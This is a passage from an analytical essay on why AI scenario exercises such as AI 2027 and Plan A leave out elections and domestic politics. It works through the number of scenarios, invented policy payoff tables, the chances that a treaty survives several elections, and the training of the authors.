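Some authors might accept all of this and still leave out politics because another axis would create too many scenarios. With *n* axes that each take two values, a full set contains 2ⁿ scenarios, so a fourth axis raises the number from eight to sixteen. If each axis has three values, four axes give 81.

Kokotajlo has said that this kind of constraint shaped *AI 2027*. He told Frazier and colleagues that with infinite time the group would have portrayed a spread of possibilities, but its resources were limited, so it chose two that branch from one point. The scenario is about 50 pages long, so sixteen scenarios of that length would fill 800 pages, and few policymakers would read them.

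Election results are especially hard to vary over a long period because the combinations multiply. Even if only the winning party matters, the three presidential elections before 2040 can produce eight sequences of winners. Combining those with eight technical scenarios gives 64 scenarios.

The same constraint also excludes technical possibilities. CFG left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, though it didn't consider such futures unlikely. A team that makes cuts like this to its own subject isn't using the constraint as an excuse to avoid politics.

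But the arithmetic only limits how many axes an exercise can have, not which ones. An author with three technical axes could replace one with politics and still have eight scenarios. To justify keeping all three, the author has to show that each matters more than politics, which brings back the arguments about importance and convergence.

The formula also overstates the work involved, since most teams don't write up every combination. Adding an election would have doubled CFG's 512 combinations, but the team could still have grouped them into ten scenarios. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, the British government's recent scenarios are based on five uncertainties, about capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Even with only two values each, these would make 32 combinations, but the government published five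 scenarios.

An author can write fewer scenarios by starting with one baseline and changing one variable at a time. With *n* variables, this takes *n* + 1 scenarios, so four variables need five scenarios instead of sixteen. But this method misses the effects of combinations. For example, a hostile government might do little harm when alignment is easy and a great deal when it is hard. An author who suspects that a particular combination matters can add it as a sixth scenario.

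### Elections as coin tosses

Election results several years away are also very hard to predict. Axios' *Everything converges in 2028* (2026) predicts that a few hundred thousand votes in a handful of states will decide the presidency, as in the last three elections. It also predicts that the parties' direction will stay unclear until early or mid-2028, including whether Democrats will embrace socialism and whether Republicans will keep to Trump's tone and style. A commenter on Herd's post quoted odds from Kalshi, a prediction market, of 22 per cent for Vance becoming president and no more than 13 per cent for anyone else.

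These numbers are a good reason for a forecaster to leave out the president's name and party. Kokotajlo's method is to choose the most likely next step each time, which doesn't help much when two steps are about equally likely. Any named winner would probably be wrong, and every detail about that person's AI policy would add another error. Readers might also argue about the choice of candidate and overlook the AI.

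It doesn't follow that elections are unimportant. CFG did explain why it dropped a presidential race, but it gave a different reason. Axios draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, warning that chief executives who aren't testing their strategies against the upheaval of 2028 could be unprepared for it.

If an outcome has even odds, that is a reason to include it in a scenario matrix. Global Government Forum reports that the British government chose its uncertainties because they were "highly important and highly uncertain". An election is also a practical axis because everyone knows when it will take place, there are usually only two likely winners, and markets publish the odds. Nobody can say when researchers will solve alignment, and experts disagree widely about how hard it is, but scenario authors rightly treat that uncertainty as a reason to vary it.

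If the decisions that matter fall between 2029 and 2033, one presidential election decides who makes most of them. Its effects could not be dismissed as "noise", because that would require the effects of many elections to cancel out, as some might over a century.

A better reason to leave out the winner's party is that it may be a weak predictor of AI policy. The poll that Herd cites found almost no partisan divide among voters, while politicians within a party can disagree widely. The commenter who quoted the Kalshi odds also compared the Democratic contenders. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has proposed a moratorium on building data centres, whereas Gavin Newsom vetoed one AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a weaker version the next year. A matrix that recorded only "Democrat" or "Republican" would put them in the same category.

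An author can solve this by varying political ideology instead of election outcomes, which avoids having to predict the president's party. Herd comes close to this approach when he argues that the real choice will happen in the primaries. He expects that by the general election, candidates will talk cautiously about AI by default, whatever they believe.

### When a variable can safely be dropped

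A variable can have a huge effect on the future without changing which decision is best. Suppose a hostile government would make every available policy less effective by the same amount. The future would be worse under that government, but the best policy would be the same. An exercise meant to find the best policy could therefore leave out the government and still give the right answer.

A scenario's author can safely leave out a variable when no plausible value of it changes which policy ranks first. If policy x has value V(x, g) under government g, and that government has probability p(g), then the policy's expected value is the sum of p(g) × V(x, g) over all possible governments. A policy with the highest V under every government also has the highest expected value, whatever the probabilities are, so the author doesn't need to forecast the election.

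CFG's decision-relevance filter is close to this test. But the team dropped the 2024 election because they considered it upstream, and an upstream variable can still change which policy is best. Anthropic's research planning probably passes the test, since a method for detecting deception in AI systems would be about as useful under either party.

In an invented example of the test, a group must choose between campaigning for a law that requires AI developers to hold a licence and working on technical safety standards. The made-up numbers measure how much good each policy would do.

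| Invented policy | Sympathetic government | Hostile government | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing law | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Technical standards | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Licensing is worth 10 under a sympathetic government and nothing under a hostile one, which would refuse to enforce the law, while standards are worth 6 under either. If the group's scenarios all assume a sympathetic government, licensing looks better. But standards are the better choice if the chance of a sympathetic government is below 60 per cent. At even odds, licensing has an expected value of only 5, so a group that ignored politics would choose the wrong policy even if it understood the technology perfectly.

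Suppose hostility also weakens the standards, reducing their value to 3 under a hostile government. At even odds they average 4.5, so licensing, which averages 5, is the better choice. Leaving politics out does not worsen the choice here, although the result still depends heavily on the government. Licensing stays ahead as long as the chance of a sympathetic government is above three-sevenths, or about 43 per cent.

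This second case fails the strict test, since standards would still be better under a hostile government. Omitting politics is harmless only because of the odds, and the group can't know that until it estimates them. It could then leave politics out of the finished scenarios, but it would have to consider politics while preparing them.

A group that leaves politics out can rank its options correctly and still make a bad decision. It would value the licensing law at 10, when the law's average value is 5. If campaigning for the law takes resources worth 7, the group would expect a net gain of 3 but face an average loss of 2. Leaving politics out would also mislead a group looking for a robust policy, because the licensing law is worthless under a hostile government, while the standards are worth at least 3 in both versions of the example.

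A group that assumes a friendly government may also fail to propose good policies. For example, a licensing law might be harder to repeal but require some concessions to pass, making it worth 8 under a sympathetic government and 5 under a hostile one. If the two governments are equally likely, the law averages 6.5, more than either of the original policies. But a group that assumed a sympathetic government would have no reason to propose it, because it would score 8 instead of 10.

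Kokotajlo told Lawfare he may regret that nothing important happens in *Plan A* until the United States and China make a deal. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first. He doubts that politics would bear out the China hawks' objection that America can't act until it is sure China will do the same. Regulation may be easier to pass at home, where there is plenty of demand for it, and it would make a deal with China more likely. His view of American politics changed which step he would put first, so politics fails the ranking test for this decision.

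### What is at stake and which responses are available

The main objection to relying on technical axes is that politics limits which responses are available, even if what is at stake depends on capabilities. Similarly, a mayor can't change how much rain falls but can order an evacuation, and may refuse to if an election is close.

*Plan A* briefly gives politics this role. The 2028 candidates debate the five plans, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that whoever wins will implement the policy they argued for. *Plan A* leaves the winner ambiguous. The technology makes the choice of plan urgent, but if the candidates argue for different plans, the election decides whether the United States races, sabotages its rival or negotiates.

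A president would also have considerable freedom to act on that choice. Herd argues that the executive could control AI companies in many ways without new authority from Congress, and that presidents have taken charge in urgent matters because the other branches move more slowly. He thinks even a temporary ban on AI systems that replace whole jobs could reduce the worst risks of a race. Because fewer people could block a president's decision, the president's own beliefs matter more.

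Defenders of technical axes can reply that what governments are willing to do depends on how dangerous the situation looks. In March 2020, governments imposed lockdowns that almost nobody would have proposed two months earlier. *Introducing Plan A* cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then shapes the future. On that view, authors should work out what the technology will require and prepare a plan, because a frightened government of either party may adopt it. This is a good reason for *Plan A* to leave its president unnamed.

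The reply holds only if the crisis frightens governments while they can still act. Herd thinks governments will probably take control, but isn't sure they will do so before someone builds an AI system capable of taking over. A crisis can also make several responses possible at once. In the spring of 2020, Denmark and Norway closed their primary schools, while Sweden kept its own open. A scenario that varied only how contagious or deadly the virus was would have missed this difference, because all three countries faced the same virus.

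## The view that governments can be treated as fixed over a long horizon

In 2020, the ministers who decided what to do about schools in Denmark, Norway and Sweden also carried out those decisions. An agreement between the United States and China to slow AI down would be harder to sustain, because successive governments would have to keep choosing it for years. Scenario writers usually avoid this difficulty by treating each government as a fixed actor. This requires two independent assumptions, that the government acts as a single decision-maker and that its goals stay the same throughout the scenario.

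### Where the fixed actor comes from

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, gave the best-known argument for writing about states this way in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). His approach is called structural realism. No world government protects states from one another, so each has to protect itself, and rivals take advantage of any that fail to. Waltz therefore thought that the distribution of power explained more about relations between states than their constitutions or leaders did. He compared states to firms, because an economist can explain why competition lowers prices without knowing who sits on any company's board.

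Waltz meant his theory to explain patterns that recur over long periods, such as the tendency of states to balance against a powerful rival. He denied that it could explain a particular government's foreign policy, so it can't be used to predict whether an American president would keep a certain treaty in 2033.

Game theorists use fixed actors too, because a game needs players with stated preferences. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an influential example that models teams competing to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where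 *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower gives up if this is at least *s* − Δ, which happens when *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), it chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, it chooses 0.6 and the chance falls to 40 per cent.

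Enmity is an ideological variable, since it measures how bad one side thinks the other's victory would be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman compare races with different levels of enmity but hold it constant within each race. Holding it constant is reasonable for a short contest between companies. In a ten-year contest between governments, voters could change it several times, and in this example halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead.

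Other political scientists had already argued against treating a government as a single decision-maker. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), Graham Allison explained the Cuban missile crisis in three ways: as the choices of rational states, as the output of organisations following routines, and as the result of bargaining among officials. Soviet crews had left their missile sites poorly camouflaged, which is easier to explain as routine than as strategy. In Washington, many of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured an air strike. The group settled on a blockade only after days of argument, and a different group might not have done so.

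Robert Putnam added voters and legislators in a 1988 article on "two-level games". A leader negotiates with a foreign government at one table and with legislators, interest groups and the public at another. Putnam called all the agreements that could gain enough support at home a "win-set". Two governments can make a deal only if it belongs to both win-sets. He also distinguished cheating from "involuntary defection", in which a leader wants to keep a promise but can't get the support to do it. For example, Woodrow Wilson helped design the League of Nations in 1919, but the Senate refused to let the United States join.

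Putnam was mainly interested in whether a deal could be ratified, but over a decade that question comes up again after every election. A new president and Congress have a new win-set. An agreement could be well inside the win-set in 2029 and outside it in 2033, even if China has complied and the technology hasn't changed.

### Averaging over many elections

Over a long enough period, there is a good case for ignoring elections and ideology. Parties alternate in office, and each may partly undo what the last one did, while the armed forces, the civil service and the country's geography stay much the same. From the late 1940s to the late 1980s, eight American presidents from both parties tried to contain the Soviet Union. They disagreed about how to do it, but somebody writing in 1950 about the world of 1985 could have assumed a hostile and heavily armed United States without predicting who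 would win any election.

To illustrate the averaging argument, suppose each presidential term pushes a policy one unit up or down with equal probability, independently of earlier terms. The average push over *m* terms then has a typical size (standard deviation) of 1/√*m*. Over a century, or 25 terms, that is 0.2, so most of the effect cancels out. Over three terms, it is 0.58. Three pushes can't cancel completely, and there is a one in four chance that they all go the same way.

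Even over a century, the effects of elections average out only for things that each government can set afresh, such as a tax rate. Where effects accumulate, the total matters, and its typical size grows with the square root of the number of terms, from 1 unit after one term to 5 after 25. Stocks of chips and published research accumulate in this way. Some changes can't be reversed at all. If one government allows a company to release a dangerous model for anyone to download, the next can't recall the copies.

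Social scientists call this path dependence, meaning that earlier events limit what can happen later. For example, Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal with Iran, and Joe Biden took office wanting to restore it. By then Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limits, and the negotiations failed, so Biden's opposite policy did not cancel the effect of Trump's.

Scenarios with short timelines also treat the government as fixed, but for the opposite reason. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives before the next inauguration, so no election can change the government in time. Scenarios with long horizons can leave elections out because there will be so many that no single one matters much.

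One argument holds for shorter horizons and the other for longer ones, but neither works for horizons of about three to fifteen years. A three-year period chosen at random has a three in four chance of including a presidential election, and a fifteen-year period always includes three or four. Three or four elections can change the government more than once, but they are too few for an average to be reliable. Much of the current debate about AI policy concerns horizons of this length.

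### Whether Plan A's agreement could last

*Plan A* spans nearly all of that range. According to the AI blogger Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the winner of the 2028 election puts a plan into effect in 2029. The resulting agreement with China has to hold until about 2040, through the elections of 2032 and 2036 and possibly that of 2040. Humans then hand some of the most important powers of government to AI systems that they have good reason to trust. *Introducing Plan A* gives control of nuclear weapons as an example. In Alexander's account, the AIs could from then on stop a leader from wrecking the agreement.

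Alexander's "wise statesman president" can't stay in office for the whole period. The Constitution limits presidents to two elected terms, so someone elected in 2028 and again in 2032 would have to leave in January 2037. *Plan A* therefore needs at least two presidents who support the agreement, and the second has to win an election after most of its drawbacks have become visible.

If each election brings a chance *p* that the new government abandons the agreement, the probability that the agreement survives *n* elections is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The values of *p* below are illustrative, and the last column represents an agreement lasting twenty years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement that might have to last longer, for "potentially decades".

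| Chance of reversal at each election | Survives two | Survives three | Survives five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 86% | 77% |
| 10% | 81% | 73% | 59% |
| 20% | 64% | 51% | 33% |
| 30% | 49% | 34% | 17% |

A risk of reversal that looks tolerable at one election becomes serious over three. For the agreement to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting through all three, the risk at each would have to be about 3.5 per cent or lower.

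The formula treats elections as independent, with the same risk each time, which is probably too pessimistic. Suppose there is an even chance that both parties will come to support the agreement, so that no election threatens it, and an even chance that they will fight over it, so that each election has a 40 per cent chance of ending it. The risk at the first election is still 20 per cent. But the chance of surviving three elections is 61 per cent, rather than the 51 per cent the formula gives, because an agreement that survives the first is more likely to be one both parties support. Whether the agreement becomes a party issue therefore matters most.

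*Plan A by AI 2040* is a largely favourable review of a scenario that limits how many robots each country may build. The review suggests that Democrats might demand strict limits to protect jobs while Republicans demanded loose ones to create wealth. It recommends leaving robots out of the main agreement for a year or two, partly because the limits would be the hardest part to negotiate with China.

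Past arms agreements give a rough idea of how large *p* might be. The United States has left several, as Chatham House's *The US and Russia* and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2024) describe. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002. Trump withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights, in 2020. He also considered letting New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, expire, but Biden extended it. The table shows how many presidential elections took place between the signing of each agreement and its end or the American exit.

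| Agreement | Elections | Elections that changed the party in the White House | American exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | 8 | 4 | After the 2000 election |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 8 | 4 | After the 2016 election |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | 7 | 4 | After the 2016 election |
| New START, 2010 | 4 | 3 | None; it expired in 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | 1 | 1 | After the 2016 election |
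| Total | 28 | 16 | 4 |

Four exits in 28 elections is a rate of 14 per cent. All four followed elections that changed the party in the White House, as 16 of the 28 did. This fits the idea that turnover endangers agreements, but the sample is tiny and only two presidents account for all the exits. The list also over-represents agreements that ended badly. Adding the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States has kept through eight elections since 1993, lowers the rate to 11 per cent. At 14 per cent, *Plan A*'s agreement would have a 63 per cent chance of surviving three elections if it were no harder to keep than those treaties, but it requires much more than they did.

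American elections were not the only threat to these agreements. Vladimir Putin suspended New START in 2023, more than a decade after it took effect and without any change of regime in Moscow. Elections also can't easily explain the longer decline that Uppsala University (2026) describes. The world made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and only two in the 2010s. American presidents of both parties governed during those years, so worsening relations between the great powers probably mattered more than who won any one election, as Waltz would have expected.

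### The authors' own estimate

*Deal Decline*, a supplement to *Plan A* from the AI Futures Project, covers the danger that the agreement falls apart. Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports the supplement's estimate as a roughly 48 per cent chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the scenario's authors, rounds this to about 50 per cent and describes it as the most underrated risk of a slowdown. It puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the agreement at about 20 per cent.

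A 48 per cent risk over ten years works out to about 6 per cent a year, or 23 per cent in each presidential term. The 23 per cent figure is close to the illustrative 20 per cent in the formula, but it covers every cause of failure, including cheating, a war over Taiwan and a change of leadership in Beijing. Xi Jinping will turn 87 in 2040, so a Chinese succession during those years is likely too.

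If each of the two elections in the first ten years carried a 20 per cent risk of ending the agreement, it would have a 64 per cent chance of surviving both. For the overall chance of survival to match the paper's estimate of 52 per cent, all other causes together could add only a 19 per cent risk over the decade. That seems low for a pact between rivals who expect each other to cheat. So either the risk from each American election is below 20 per cent, or the paper's estimate is too optimistic.

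*Five counterintuitive insights* describes the risk as building up every year and does not mention elections. That omission alone does not make the 48 per cent estimate wrong, because an overall estimate can include elections without naming them. But the risk from elections would be concentrated in the first year or two of a new presidency, around 2033 and 2037, rather than building up every year. Negotiators who knew this could avoid scheduling the most delicate steps for those years.

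The possibility of collapse already affects which policies *Plan A* favors, whether or not its reasoning took voters into account. According to Zvi, *Plan A* favors its own approach over Plan S, a complete shutdown, mainly because a shutdown would be unstable and hard to get support for. Alexander likewise argues that the two countries should get what they want from the agreement "within a decade or two", and notes that START and New START together lasted a few decades.

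They also tried to make a collapse less dangerous. Chips built up during the agreement would speed up any later race, a problem they call "dry tinder", so a failed slowdown could leave the world worse off than no slowdown. In the scenario, the United States therefore builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada. Neither could defend them there, so each would destroy its own chips if the deal broke down, and both would fall back on smaller stores agreed in advance. This precaution works the same way whether a Chinese violation or an American election ends the deal, so an author who includes it has less need to predict who might cause a collapse.

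A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed going further by dismantling advanced chip factories and the machines they depend on. The reader estimated that rebuilding them would take ten to twenty years, long enough for governments to revive a failed agreement. This would also support the averaging argument, because if no president could undo the slowdown in one term, a hostile government would cause a delay that its successor might still reverse. One author thought the idea might be as good as *Plan A* or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would have a much greater advantage if everyone else had given up their chips.

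### Critics and replies

Friedman's main objection to *Plan A* is that the United States "is not a unitary executive machine". Companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, courts decide property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Even a president with a mandate from the voters would face these constraints. The objection is close to Allison's criticism of the rational state, and it applies from the agreement's first day.

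A reader of the announcement made almost the opposite criticism, that the scenario carefully separates the interests of the American president, Congress and the heads of the AI companies but treats China as a single actor. The reader argued that an agreement might make the average Chinese citizen much richer while weakening the Communist Party's leaders, who would have to sign it. Another commenter replied that those leaders would be in greater danger if they lost the race. The reader's criticism is compatible with the opposite one, because *Plan A* includes several American actors in 2029 but gives much less attention to how their successors might differ.

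Friedman also argues that technical monitoring can't solve the problem of succession, because inspectors can detect violations but can't give a country a reason to stay in "as technology, leadership, and relative power change". *Plan A by AI 2040* is more hopeful, because in the scenario reliable lie detectors make cheating very hard by the late 2030s. But a new president who disliked the agreement wouldn't need to cheat and could announce a withdrawal openly, as Bush and Trump did.

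Fear of an erratic successor could even prevent an agreement. A critic of the AI Futures Project points out that each country would be putting much of its economy at the other's mercy. Chinese officials might refuse if they feared a "senile or unstable" American president could set off the destruction of everyone's chips. The critic also complains that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before that point, beyond the two leaders bargaining and threatening each other. The project replied that it had debated how much structure to impose, and that even a loose arrangement would be a great improvement on none. That may be true, but without a procedure the agreement depends more on who the two leaders are.

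*Plan A* is meant as a recommendation, not a forecast, and that is its writers' general answer to complaints about realism. Friedman reports that they each gave it only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. Zvi quotes Kokotajlo as saying that people should recommend what would be good even if their audience probably won't listen. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that no president would propose such a deal.

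This reply is less convincing for 2033 or 2037. The president who takes the advice can't make the next president take it, so the advice has to allow for a hostile successor. The agreement was designed to work even if China tried to cheat. It could also be designed to cope with a hostile American government, while still assuming a wise president at the start.

Friedman suggests that such a plan might begin with narrow obligations and limited inspections, allow concessions to be reversed, set notice periods for withdrawal, and rest on domestic laws "capable of surviving leadership turnover". A formal treaty might also help. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* describes legally binding treaties as the most stable form of arms control because they are comparatively hard to leave. In the United States, they need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which usually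 requires votes from both parties. Even so, presidents withdrew from the ABM and INF treaties, both of which the Senate had approved, without seeking its consent.

Friedman's gradual approach also takes time, and *Plan A* predicts that there won't be much, with superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments do nothing. A president who took office in 2029 and spent four years winning over the Senate might have a very durable agreement by 2033, but that would be three years after the predicted date. If superintelligence is further away, a slower start does less harm, and the agreement has to last through more elections.

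## The view that the authors' training explains the omission

Planning for a hostile successor requires some knowledge of how parties, elections and the Senate work. Most AI scenario writers trained in subjects such as computer science, mathematics, philosophy and forecasting, and few seem to have studied elections or parties. According to the training explanation, they vary the factors they know how to model and hold the rest fixed.

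This view attributes the omission to what the authors know about politics, not to whether they like it. A computer scientist might be happy to include an election but have no idea what it would change, and someone who finds party politics tiresome may still know a lot about it. Adding a political scientist could fill a gap in a team's knowledge but could do little if the team wanted to keep politics out.

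The explanation is plausible because people write scenarios by repeatedly asking what would happen next, which they can answer only where they understand the causes. For AI progress, they can extend past trends in computing power and test scores. For a midterm election, they would need to know how a new majority changes the committees in Congress, which bills come to a vote and how investigations take up a White House's time. Many of these writers know game theory, so they can instead treat the government as an actor whose goals don't change.

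This explanation is not necessarily a criticism. An author who can't predict an election's effects has a good reason to leave it out, since a guess would add detail without adding knowledge. Authors can also omit a variable because they don't understand it and still be right that it matters little.

### What the authors studied

Kokotajlo has a bachelor's and a master's degree in philosophy, according to his Wikipedia article, and later worked on scenario planning in OpenAI's governance team. Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist. The AI Futures Project's staff page describes most of their co-authors on *AI 2027* and *Plan A*. Eli Lifland forecasts AI capabilities and ranks second on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting tournament. Romeo Dean studied computer science at Harvard and specialises in AI chips, and Brendan Halstead is finishing a mathematics degree at MIT.

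Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and was lead author of *Plan A*, is a partial exception. He did technical safety research but also founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that Astral Codex Ten describes as advising policymakers "on both sides of the aisle". Both teams therefore included someone who had dealt with politicians. The 2028 campaign has a larger role in *Plan A*, which fits the training explanation. But AI had become a bigger political issue in the fifteen months between the two scenarios, which could explain the difference equally well.

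The project also employs people with some background in government who are not named as authors of either scenario. Its chief of staff has a master's degree in public policy and management, and its managing director held internships in New York City policy and government.

The supplements to *Plan A* mostly follow the authors' expertise. Those that Alexander mentions in *Introducing Plan A* cover hidden chips, verification, forecasting tools, economics, alignment and the governance of space, but not Congress or elections. However, the material on space includes what kind of auction should decide who gets how many galaxies. Nobody has professional experience of that, so the authors are evidently willing to work on unfamiliar questions that interest them. Still, an auction has rules and an optimal design, and a mathematician may find it more approachable than a Senate vote.

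The three people who ran Intelligence Rising also came from outside political science. Shahar Avin has a doctorate in the history and philosophy of science, James Fox has one in computer science, and Ross Gruetzemacher has one in management information systems, with a dissertation on forecasting AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list these backgrounds because players can attempt almost anything, so the outcome depends on what the facilitator knows. If a player asks Congress to nationalise a company, a computer scientist may have to judge whether Congress would agree.

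Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias. They helped design the game they ran and recruited new facilitators through their professional networks. The players were unlikely to correct a shared gap in political knowledge, because most came from similar circles. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

### Surveys of the wider field

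Many of these authors belong to, or work closely with, the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Dullaghan (2019), in *EA Survey 2019 Series*, reports on the movement's survey of its own members. Of 1,916 members, a majority had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). Computer science and mathematics were the most common subjects, with economics third and philosophy fifth.

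The funder Open Philanthropy surveyed a group closer to the people who write scenarios. Respondents worked on risks to humanity's long-term future, or wanted to, and included specialists in AI policy and forecasting. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) found that 68 per cent had studied a STEM subject at some level, compared with roughly 45 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2015. The difference is substantial, but about a third of respondents had not studied one, and some of the 68 per cent may have studied politics as well.

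Data on occupations suggest the same. *2022 survey results* covers respondents from LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Of the 178 people who gave a profession, 105 worked with computers and four worked in law. The list had no category for politics or government, so a campaign manager would probably have had to choose "other", a category that 11 people chose. In *EA Survey 2022*, fewer than 10 per cent of respondents chose government and policy as their main career path.

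None of these surveys took a random sample or reported how many people had studied political science. The number is probably small, but it would be small in most groups, because only about 2 per cent of American bachelor's degrees are in the subject. To support the training explanation, the surveys would have to show that political scientists are rarer among AI scenario writers than among, say, energy or climate scenario writers.

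The field has also changed since most of these surveys. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 300 full-time workers did technical AI safety work in 2022 and 100 did non-technical work. By 2025 the figures were about 600 and 500, so the non-technical share had risen from 25 to 45 per cent. Some of the newcomers have worked in electoral politics. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, according to its *Team* page, has a former congressman as president and a senator's former chief of staff in charge of government affairs. Scenario writers who look for this kind of expertise can therefore find it.

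Perhaps few of the newcomers work on scenarios, though. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field that counts its notable events, finds that foundations and strategy fell from 67 per cent of events in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent by 2024–2026. If scenario writing belongs under strategy, where it fits best, it is a small part of the field, and the average background of people in AI safety is a poor guide to the backgrounds of the few dozen who write scenarios.

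### Training after university

A degree is only part of a person's training. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) study how people in AI safety learn what to work on and what counts as knowledge. They call the field an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They say four activities hold it together: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Their paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company and suddenly realises that the same community is increasingly shaping how policymakers think about AI.

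Their account suggests a better version of the training explanation. A newcomer with a politics degree would read the same forums as everyone else and learn to argue about timelines and alignment, because colleagues can judge work on those subjects. That person might then write a scenario much like a computer scientist's. Hiring political scientists one at a time would make little difference if they had to win the respect of people who don't study politics.

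Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but may also have deprived them of some of its strengths. One of those strengths is review by strangers, and a political scientist asked to referee *AI 2027* would probably have noticed that it leaves out the midterms.

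Ahmed and colleagues don't examine how scenario writers choose their axes, so their study supports a mechanism but doesn't show that it operates in scenario exercises. They are also outside critics of the field. Their article appeared in a special issue whose contributors criticized the AI industry's power over research, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. This doesn't justify dismissing their account, but members of the community might describe the same forums as places where outsiders' objections are heard.

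### What the explanation predicts

If training explains the omission, we would expect elections to matter in scenarios written by political professionals but not in those written by technical people. "Imagine", New Consensus's story about President Park, fits the first prediction well, since much of it concerns how she wins. A local news crew films her two-minute outburst after General Motors lays her off, and the video gets a hundred million views in two days. She tours the country for two years and recruits her future cabinet in livestreamed conversations. In the last month of the campaign, she receives a billion dollars in donations and spends it on advertising. Once in office, she presses Congress by recruiting challengers to members who oppose her.

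AI gets much less attention. Free models match the leading companies' own for practical purposes, the companies can't service their debts, and Park turns their data centres into public utilities. There is nothing about how the models improve or whether anyone can control them. *AI 2027* has the opposite balance. It describes in detail how each model is trained and explains in a footnote why Congress does nothing.

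The dates also suggest that these writers know their subject. Park wins on 7 November 2028, the correct date for the election, and completes her first hundred days by May 2029, whereas the Centre for Future Generations has a president taking office in the middle of 2031. But writers who know politics can still skip the hard parts when they want their candidate to win. "Imagine" doesn't explain how Park, an independent, gets onto the ballot in every state or wins a majority in the Electoral College. Without that majority, the House of Representatives would choose the president, and its members belong almost entirely to the two parties she has just beaten.

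It is also unclear whether New Consensus counts as a case of political training. Saikat Chakrabarti, who has led the organisation, studied computer science at Harvard and was an early engineer at the payments company Stripe before becoming Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's first chief of staff in Congress. If his background influenced the organisation's approach, his years in politics must have mattered more than his degree.

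A workshop in Ottawa in March 2025 doesn't fit the prediction well. Duncan Cass-Beggs, the lead author of its report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, has worked on public policy for more than 25 years and used to run strategic foresight at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister, co-hosted the workshop, and the 30 or so participants included security and intelligence officials. Yet Cass-Beggs and his co-author da Mota vary only three things in their scenarios: AI capabilities, how controllable the systems are, and the number of leading developers and the distance between them. They say they kept to three variables for simplicity. They recommend safeguards against one political leader or faction taking control of AI, but they don't vary who the leaders are.

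CFG's omission is also hard to explain by training. Its team included people with foresight experience in the EU and elsewhere, and it modelled its work partly on a set of climate scenarios that it valued for including inequality and government capacity. It also considered the 2024 election and gave a reason for leaving it out, so the omission can't be due to ignorance that elections matter. Training may still have influenced what seemed "upstream". CFG drew its main evidence about drivers from specialists in AI, computing and safety, and it chose its outside reviewers for their knowledge of advanced AI.

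Intelligence Rising contradicts the second prediction. Its designers had no stated training in politics, yet an election in the game can give the presidency to the other party, and the designers list elections among the twelve themes that recurred in play.

| Exercise | Authors' background | Prediction | Role of elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Consensus, "Imagine" | Politics and policy | Important | The plot depends on one |
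| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Public policy and foresight | Important | Not one of the variables |
| CFG | Foresight and AI policy | Unclear | Considered, then dropped as an axis |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Intelligence Rising | Philosophy of science, computing, information systems | Unimportant | Can change the president |
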